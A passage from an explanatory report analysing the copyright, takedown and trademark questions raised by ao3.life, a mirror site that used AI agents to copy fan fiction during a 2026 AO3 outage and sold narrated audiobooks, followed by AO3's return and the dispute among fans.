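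OTW's position seems stronger for the typical AO3 story. Anderson had hoped to sell his outline to a studio, while AO3's writers give their stories away. But fair use depends on the individual work, and a close retelling of a film would be harder to defend than the coffee shop story. Canadian law has an explicit exception for non-commercial user-generated content, as long as the creator credits the source and the new work doesn't substitute for it.

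Ganesh could have cited Anderson's case in his defence, arguing that the stories were themselves infringing and so their authors had no copyright to enforce. That would have been risky, because he was selling audiobooks of the stories. If they infringed the rights of the company that owns *Star Trek*, the company could have sued him.

### Why a stranger's sales worry fan writers

A subheading in Bartolome's article on the copy sites described the fallout as "putting fandom's protections at risk". In strict legal terms this seems overstated. Fair use depends on what a particular person did with the work, so a writer's free story doesn't become commercial when someone else sells a recording of it.

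The practical risk is more believable. Media companies mostly tolerate fan fiction, but they could tolerate it less if people start making money from it. During the Word-Stream dispute, *Hundred of Fics Stolen by A.I. Scraper for Profit* asked what would happen when DC Comics stepped in, since Weitzman was indirectly profiting from characters owned by companies much richer than he was. A company that stepped in might take action against only the seller, or it might try to have the stories removed too. Paid audiobooks would also give it some evidence of a market it could claim for itself.

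A writer who accepted Ganesh's 91% would have had a weaker fair use argument, because she would have been earning money from someone else's characters. But earning money doesn't automatically rule out fair use.

Suing also carries a risk, because the defendant can bring up the writer's own use of the characters. A ruling that a fan story was unlawful would worry many people besides the plaintiff. Asking a site to remove a story seems much safer in this respect than suing. The Allard School of Law post describes a commenter on OTW's statement about AI who raised a broader concern, asking whether stricter copyright enforcement was in fans' interest at all.

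### How the law applies to what ao3.life did

Section 106 gives copyright owners several separate rights, and ao3.life appears to have infringed most of them.

| What happened on ao3.life | The author's right |
|---|---|
| AI agents downloaded stories, and Ganesh stored converted copies | To reproduce the work |
| Visitors downloaded EPUBs | To distribute copies to the public |
| Visitors read stories on the site | To display the work publicly |
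| Software turned a story into an audio file | To reproduce the work, and probably to make derivative works |
| Visitors listened to samples and audiobooks | To perform the work publicly |

Free copies can infringe these rights just as paid ones can, so dropping the audiobooks would have left Ganesh with most of his legal problem.

An AI narration can count as a performance, because the definition of "perform" in govinfo covers reciting a work by means of any device. A performance is public even if members of the public hear it in different places at different times. The definition of a derivative work mentions sound recordings, but someone could argue that a word-for-word synthetic reading adds nothing and is only a copy. That argument would hardly help Ganesh, since copying also requires permission.

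A similar argument arose in 2009 over Amazon's Kindle 2, an e-reader that could read books aloud. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, complained that Amazon hadn't paid for audio rights. Amazon maintained that the feature was legal but let publishers switch it off. ao3.life's recordings are much harder to defend, because the site made them from unauthorised copies and supplied them to the public, whereas a Kindle owner listened in private to a book she had bought.

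Ganesh might also have claimed fair use, arguing that he was keeping stories available in an emergency, that reading was free, and that authors lost no sales because they weren't selling anything. The last point has some force, but he copied whole stories so that people could read them, which is what the authors had posted them for. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence from a nonprofit that had scanned printed books and lent out the copies for free. The publishers in that case did have an e-book market to lose, but the Internet Archive wasn't charging anyone and had bought or been given the books it scanned. Ganesh's defence would have been weaker still for drafts, because courts give authors more protection before they publish.

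Some of the anger at ao3.life was about AI training, which is a separate legal dispute because narrating a story doesn't train a model on it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California found that training a model on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. The finding on training would therefore have given little help to someone republishing the stories.

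### The takedown notice

The takedown notice comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which added section 512 to US copyright law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*, Congress worried that liability for users' infringing posts could cripple online services. Under section 512, a service that stores files for its users doesn't owe damages for their infringements if it meets certain conditions, including removing material promptly when the copyright owner sends a proper notice.

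According to section 512, in the text on govinfo, a notice must include substantially all of the following:

- a physical or electronic signature
- the name of the copied work, or a representative list if the notice covers several works on one site
- enough information for the service to find the copies
- contact details for the sender
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised
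- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender is the owner or acts for the owner

AO3's *DMCA Policy* requires much the same from anyone who complains about a work on AO3 itself. AO3 offers its own writers a template that they can sign with a pseudonym. Kingston had believed that a formal notice would require her to give Weitzman her legal name, and many writers probably think the same. The statute gives a postal address and telephone number as examples of contact details, so an email address may be enough, although a cautious company could ask for more. An author can also authorise someone else to sign, such as a lawyer or a friend who doesn't mind being identified, and the template in AO3 (2015) has a space for that person's name.

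Anyone using the template is asked for a link to an authorised copy of the story. An AO3 link would still have identified the story during the outage, even though nobody could open it. A draft or deleted story has no such link, but the statute only requires the sender to identify the work, so a title and description should be enough.

If a notice identifies the work, the copy and the sender but leaves out one of the formal statements, the service must promptly contact the sender or take other reasonable steps to help complete the notice. Otherwise, a court may treat the notice as evidence that the service knew about the infringement.

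### Could ao3.life claim the same protection?

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act's safe harbor almost certainly didn't protect ao3.life. It covers storage "at the direction of a user", as when somebody puts stories in a Google Drive and Google stores them. By Ganesh's own account, his AI agents found the stories and he, not the site's visitors, loaded them into the site. The agents were his tools, so they wouldn't count as users either.

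Section 512 has separate protections for search engines and for temporary copies a service makes while passing material along. A site that only linked to shared drives might have had an argument under the first. ao3.life stored its own copies and served them to visitors, so neither protection applies.

Ganesh would probably have failed other conditions too. A service must register an agent for notices with the Copyright Office, giving a name, address and phone number. An email address on the homepage isn't enough. A service also loses protection if it can control the infringement and earns money directly from it. Ganesh chose what went on the site and charged for the audio, although the financial benefit from 11 sales would be small.

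Smith, Weitzman and Ganesh all behaved as if offering to remove works on request was legally enough. That is roughly the rule for a company that hosts other people's uploads, but someone who gathers the works personally needs permission or a legal exception before copying them. Removing a story quickly limits the harm and might make a judge more sympathetic, but it doesn't undo the infringement.

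The demand for proof through an AO3 profile had no basis in section 512 either. The statute relies on the signed statements in a notice, and anyone who lies about infringement in one can owe damages to the people harmed. A host that received a complete notice and also insisted on a profile note would risk losing its protection. Ganesh had no protection to lose, so he could ask for more proof, but an author who refused kept all her rights.

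### Going to the host or the registrar

The company that stored ao3.life's files had a much stronger claim to protection, because Ganesh was its user. That protection also gave it a reason to act on notices. Authors could have written to this host instead of giving their email addresses to Ganesh, a stranger they suspected of phishing. They would still have had to trust the host not to share the addresses, since hosts often pass complaints on to the customer.

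A host must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances. If a few dozen authors had sent the host complete notices, it might therefore have taken down the whole site, whereas emails from them to Ganesh would have removed only their own stories.

A customer can object by sending a counter-notice, as nyuuzyou did over the AO3 dataset. The host must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner files a lawsuit. To send a valid counter-notice, Ganesh would have had to give his name, address and telephone number, and state under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. He probably would not have wanted to do that, but a site owner who was willing to could have had the material restored, since few fan writers can start a lawsuit in two weeks.

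A domain registrar, the company that sells a web address, can suspend the address if the customer has broken its terms, but registrars vary in how willing they are to do this without a court order. The registrar doesn't store the stories, so it can't remove individual ones. Suspending the address would leave the files intact, and the site could reappear at another address.

### What a US lawsuit would involve

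An American author who owns a copyright must still register the work with the Copyright Office before she can sue, according to section 411 on govinfo. Hardly any fan fiction writers do this, because it costs money and they have no sales to protect.

The rule applies to a "United States work", which includes anything first published in the US. A writer in Germany might be exempt, but a story posted on AO3 becomes available in every country at once, and US courts have disagreed about whether that counts as publication in the United States. An unpublished draft is a United States work only if all its authors are American or live in the US, so the German writer could sue over a draft without registering it.

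Late registration also limits the damages an author can recover. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies* describes two ways to calculate an award. Statutory damages require no proof of loss and range from $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The alternative is the author's actual loss plus the infringer's profits.

Most authors could claim only their actual losses and the infringer's profits, because Section 412 of the Copyright Act (govinfo) rules out statutory damages and lawyers' fees if the infringement began before registration. This applies to foreign authors too. A fan who gives her stories away has no lost sales to prove. If Ganesh sold one audiobook of her story for $10, his profit from it would be at most $10, and if nobody bought it, there would be no profit to claim. A lawyer would be unlikely to take such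 a case for a share of the award.

New stories are an exception, because an author who registers within three months of first publication keeps the right to statutory damages. If she first posted a story on 20 October 2026 and ao3.life copied it in November, she has until 20 January 2027 to register. This assumes that posting on AO3 counts as publication, which seems likely because the download button offers copies to everyone. Most of the archive, however, is far more than three months old. The $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz* paid roughly $3,000 for each eligible book and excluded books that nobody had registered in time.

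A judge can also order the infringer to stop (an injunction) and to destroy the copies. Destruction would matter more than money to many authors, because Ganesh may still have the files. Authors have three years to bring a claim, until about November 2029.

Privacy is another obstacle. The Copyright Office accepts works under a pseudonym, but US courts normally expect plaintiffs to use their real names and rarely make exceptions. An author of explicit stories could have to give up her anonymity to win $10. Rosenblatt has said that many fan writers don't pursue their rights because they don't know enough about them, lack the money or don't want to deal with the legal complexity.

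The author would also have to find out whom to sue. Section 512 lets a copyright owner ask a court clerk for a subpoena that orders a service to identify an alleged infringer. She has to submit a copy of her takedown notice and swear to use the information only to protect her copyright, but she doesn't need to file a lawsuit first. The subpoena works only if a US court has power over the service.

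### An operator who says he is 17 and in India

Ganesh signed his apology as "a 17 year old from India". Nobody has confirmed either detail, but if both are true, a US lawsuit becomes even less practical. The court would need a sufficient connection between him and the United States. American visitors to the site might provide one, but US copyright law generally doesn't reach copying that happens entirely abroad, and he hasn't said where his 40 virtual machines were running. If the author won, she would have to bring a new case in India to enforce the judgment. The Copyright Claims Board, a cheaper US tribunal for small disputes, can't hear claims against people who live abroad.

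His age wouldn't excuse the infringement. In 2003 American record companies sued a 12-year-old for sharing songs online, and her mother settled for $2,000. Few people considered that a success for the companies, and fan writers might not want to bring a similar suit.

Suing in an Indian court would be more direct. India and the United States both belong to the Berne Convention, a treaty under which countries protect each other's authors, and Indian law doesn't require registration before a lawsuit. The main remedies, under section 55 of India's Copyright Act of 1957, are an injunction, damages and an account of profits, in which the infringer hands over what he earned. An infringer who had no reason to think that a work was under copyright doesn't owe damages, but Ganesh could hardly claim this after writing on his homepage that every work belonged to its author. Because he is under 18, the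 court would appoint a guardian to represent him.

An author would have to hire an Indian lawyer to sue a teenager over a site that has already closed. She could realistically gain only an order to delete the files, and she would have trouble checking whether he obeyed it.

### OTW's claim to the name

OTW couldn't sue over the stories because it doesn't own them. AO3's terms give OTW permission only to display a work, so it can't send copyright notices on its own behalf for millions of stories. Writers who wanted OTW to shut ao3.life down on Monday may not have realised this.

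OTW does have an interest in AO3's name. AO3 said in its post about the apps that OTW uses trademark law to stop their makers from passing them off as official OTW projects. Trademark law protects names that identify who provides a service, and the usual test is whether the public is likely to be confused. ao3.life used the archive's name in its address and on its homepage, and offered the same stories to the same readers while the real site was down. Ganesh could have replied that he was only describing where the stories came from, but he could have done that without putting AO3 in the address. OTW's claim looks strong, and it wouldn't depend entirely on registration because US law also protects unregistered names.

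OTW could also have challenged the web address without going to court. ICANN, the organisation that oversees domain names, has a policy that lets a trademark owner get an address cancelled or transferred. The owner must show that the address is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. Bad faith would probably have been the main argument, given the 91% offer and the apology. These cases usually take about two months, and ao3.life was open for about a day.

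A trademark claim would have had one big advantage over the authors' claims, since OTW could have challenged the whole site at once without involving any writers. But Ganesh could have responded by moving the site to an address without "AO3" in it and keeping the stories up.

If the cease-and-desist demand that Ganesh mentioned covered only particular stories, as he suggested, it more likely came from an author, or someone acting for one, than from OTW defending its name.

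## After the closure: other copies, AO3's return and the dispute among fans

Closing ao3.life did not affect the shared drives that Ganesh's agents had copied from, which belonged to other people, or the files that visitors had already downloaded. Similar sites had also appeared that week. Most authors could do little about the copies until AO3 came back on 15 November, and by then some were saying they would delete their stories from AO3 as well.

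### What stayed in circulation

Ganesh left his apology at the site's address, with a link to the list of more than 70,000 sources. He set the apology page not to appear in search results, so people are less likely to find the list by accident.

The list could help authors as well as copiers. A writer who finds her own Google Docs draft on it can turn off sharing, and the link will stop working for everyone else. If the link leads to a stranger's drive, she has to either persuade the owner to remove her story or send Google a takedown notice. Anyone who wanted to rebuild the site could use the list instead of searching for the links. The list should become less useful over time, as people delete their folders or stop sharing them.

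Nobody can take back the EPUBs that visitors downloaded. Ganesh didn't say how many they downloaded, only that they used "terabytes of bandwidth". If an EPUB is 400,000 bytes, one terabyte is enough for 2.5 million downloads, or about 20 per visitor. The real number was probably much lower, since web pages and audio samples used bandwidth too. But if each visitor downloaded just one story, more than 126,000 files are now on devices that the authors can't trace.

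### The other copy sites

ao3.life wasn't the first mirror site of the outage, meaning a site that republishes the contents of another. According to Minkel, such sites were appearing by the second day, about two days before Ganesh opened his. Parrish (2026), in *The World’s Favorite Fanfiction Website Has Finally Returned*, described several "AI-slop-powered imitators" filled with stories that someone had scraped from AO3 before the shutdown.

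Ganesh denied any connection with four other sites, ao3.ca, blk-archive, fanfic.party and ficatlas, and ended his list with "etc.", so he evidently knew of more. It isn't clear what became of the four or how many stories each held. Most of the press coverage was about ao3.life, probably because it charged money, so another site could have closed or carried on unreported.

OTW's trademark argument would be strongest against ao3.ca, which, like ao3.life, used the archive's name in its address. The other three names don't include "AO3". An author whose story appeared on any of these sites would have much the same copyright claim as they would against ao3.life.

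Avery, the *Heated Rivalry* writer, also had stories removed from SquidgeWorld, according to Reed. Users upload the stories to this fan-run archive, so a reader may have reposted hers there. Walter Hopgood, speaking for its parent site Squidge.org, said it removes works posted without the author's permission. An author who complains to an established archive also knows who will read her complaint.

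OTW doesn't seem to have announced a lawsuit or other formal legal action against ao3.life or the other sites. On 1 November, the day ao3.life opened, OTW posted safety advice on Tumblr. *AO3 Returns After 'Security Incident' Took The Fan Fiction Website Offline* (Carpenter, 2026) reports that OTW told fans not to download files from just anyone, to ignore offers of "private access to AO3", and to assume that any site's claim to be an AO3 mirror was false. The advice was useful to readers but didn't help authors whose stories were already on such a site.

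OTW had told people who reported ao3.life that it was taking action, and it may have written privately to the companies hosting some of the sites. Its AO3 status notices up to 4 December don't mention the copies.

### AO3 returns with features missing

The Organization for Transformative Works brought AO3 back in stages, which it had said on 30 October it might do.

| Time (UTC) | What OTW announced |
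|---|---|
| 15 November, 08:00 | AO3 is back, but without user icons or the tool for importing stories from other sites, and with downloads only in HTML |
| 17 November, 17:06 | People can create accounts by invitation again |
| 19 November, 11:27 | AO3 is offline for "preventative maintenance" |
| 19 November, 23:47 | AO3 is back, with the same features missing |
| 4 December, 03:58 | The features are still missing, and OTW can't say when they will return |

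The outage of 19 November lasted about 12 hours. Before the site returned, OTW warned that it might have to take a partly restored site down again without notice. It also slowed visitors' access to cope with the number of people returning. Stanfill, the professor who had commented on AI and security, told the Associated Press that the return was "relatively quick", and compared the outage to a recent one at Microsoft, which has far more money and paid staff.

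HTML, the format of ordinary web pages, opens in any browser, but many people who use e-readers prefer EPUB. OTW hasn't said that it restricted downloads because of the copying. On 15 November it said it had switched off some features so that the site could return before the four-week mark. On 4 December it wrote that it was still working out what security measures it needed before restoring the features.

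The restriction would also do little to prevent copying, because an HTML download contains the whole story and free software can turn it into an EPUB in seconds. OTW also switched off icons and imports, neither of which helps anyone copy stories from AO3. This is only a guess, but all of these features probably require the server to handle outside files or run extra conversion software, which are common sources of security flaws.

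The missing formats gave some readers a reason to keep using the drives. AO3 no longer offered EPUBs, but readers who wanted them for an e-reader could still find them in shared folders.

OTW gave writers until 29 November to save their old drafts before automatic deletion resumed. The deletion date shown on each draft didn't change, so a draft begun on 10 October was still marked for deletion on 9 November, even though OTW would keep it until 29 November. Writers who hadn't seen OTW's notice might have assumed that their drafts were already gone.

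### Minkel's argument about an older rift

On 20 November the fan culture publication Fansplaining ran Minkel's long article on the outage. She argues that the outage exposed a rift that had been growing for years between fan fiction writers and their readers. In her view, the quarrels over drives, mirror sites and comments all came from the same "disconnect", in which people missed the stories but gave little thought to the authors.

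Minkel had made part of this argument in her December 2024 essay for Fansplaining. She wrote that AI companies, publishers and a fast-growing audience all wanted fan fiction, and that many of them saw it as "content" to be mined. Many new readers had little connection to the fandoms the stories came from, and *Heated Rivalry* has since brought in many more.

Minkel traces the problem partly to a change in where fans meet. On LiveJournal, a writer often posted stories in the same journal where she talked to her friends, so readers could hardly avoid meeting her. AO3 hosts the stories, but most of the conversation happens on Tumblr, Discord or TikTok, so a reader can get through hundreds of stories without learning anything about their writers. Minkel argues that a community in which people know one another can't keep growing the way an archive can.

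AO3 had nearly 40 billion page views and nearly 2.6 million new works in 2025, according to OTW figures reported by the Associated Press. That is roughly 15,000 views for each new work. Page views are a crude measure, since one person reading a long story can account for dozens, but few of those views can have led to a conversation with the author.

The earlier cases support her claim that the rift is older than the outage. The Etsy sellers and Word-Stream both treated stories as stock to sell while AO3 was working normally. Ganesh only partly fits her description, because he gave some thought to the authors when he offered them most of the money.

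Fans did not divide neatly into writers and readers. Many writers read more fan fiction than they write, and some defended downloading during the outage. Avery was happy for fans to share her stories privately. Some of the behaviour may also have come from panic rather than a settled attitude to fiction. Avery told Wired, in remarks that Reed quotes, that the shutdown "made so many people so crazy that they couldn't get their fix", and hoped that people would "go back to normal" once it ended.

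### What the 100 responses can show

Minkel consulted many longtime observers of fandom, including Lowe, and invited fans to comment through an online form. She closed the form after 100 people had responded. They wrote 42,000 words in total, an average of 420 each.

The responses can't show how common the respondents' views were. Minkel's call for responses, in *Fansplaining/AO3 Outage*, asked especially for writers and invited people to contribute if they had "feelings about the past few weeks", so anyone who was indifferent had little reason to reply. The introduction also mentioned "readers vs writers" and linked to the 2024 essay, so respondents knew how Minkel was thinking about the subject before they began. Since the form filled up quickly, it probably favoured people who already followed her or spent a lot of time online.

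The responses are better evidence of what writers objected to and why. Minkel wanted to hear from people outside social media, where algorithms push the angriest posts furthest, and a private form with room for long answers suited that aim. Respondents could use a pseudonym or stay anonymous in the article, which would have helped those who feared being attacked online. Readers who had used the drives and saw nothing wrong with them were less likely to take part, so the responses probably give a much fuller account of the writers' side than of theirs.

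To find out whether the outage changed many people's minds, someone would need to ask a random sample of AO3 users about their attitudes before and after it. Even then, their memories of their earlier views would be unreliable.

### Writers who planned to delete their work

Minkel wrote that by the time the first anger had died down, some writers were saying they would delete all their work when AO3 came back. It is hard to say how many did. She observed that by 20 November people were posting, reading and commenting again, so there was no obvious mass departure.

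AO3's public total of works wouldn't show a smaller wave of deletions. At the 2025 rate, users add about 7,100 works a day, so if 5,000 writers had each deleted ten stories, a week of new works would have replaced them. The total also wouldn't show any move to the archive lock, since locked stories are still on AO3. Someone could measure both by checking a random sample of story links from before the outage, if the sample was large enough to distinguish the effect from ordinary deletions.

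Deleting a story now does little to control the copies. It removes the version that the author can correct and leaves others, perhaps including an old draft, beyond her control. It also deprives considerate readers, who may not have saved the story because they expected to find it on AO3. A writer may still want to delete her stories because she doesn't want to keep giving work to people who she thinks feel entitled to it. Avery, who had been looking forward to AO3's return, said the dispute had "left a sour taste in my mouth".

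Locking is a milder choice, but it doesn't remove copies already in the drives either. It also shuts out people without accounts, and nobody could create one until 17 November.

### Readers who wanted to keep their copies

AO3's return weakened the case for sharing copies in public. During the outage, readers could say they had no other way to get the stories, but after 15 November most of the originals were available again. The case for keeping a private copy hardly changed, because AO3 went down again four days later and writers were threatening to delete popular stories. Those threats may have led readers to save more copies, which would have given writers another reason to worry.

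Both sides could appeal to the archive's founding aims. On 17 November, Coppa (2026) celebrated AO3's return with *An Archive Of Our Own \o/!*, which reprints part of her history of how the project began. The excerpt includes a list of features that a fan called Astolat proposed in May 2007. Astolat wanted an archive "run BY fanfic readers FOR fanfic readers" that would not hide from Google and could hold millions of stories. Astolat also wanted writers to be able to upload, edit and delete their own work.

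Coppa also describes OTW's purpose as giving access to fan works and preserving their history. A reader who saves a story that its author later deletes could fairly claim to be preserving fan history. The author could reply that the founders promised her control over her own stories, including the right to remove them. AO3 can let her remove a story from its own site, but it can't make readers delete their saved copies.

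Astolat wanted an archive that anyone could find, but that openness has also become riskier for writers. In 2007, posting a story publicly mainly brought it more readers and strengthened the public case that fan fiction was legal. Now a stranger with a few AI agents can also copy it along with millions of others. Locking every story would reduce that risk but hide the archive from newcomers, some of whom later become writers.
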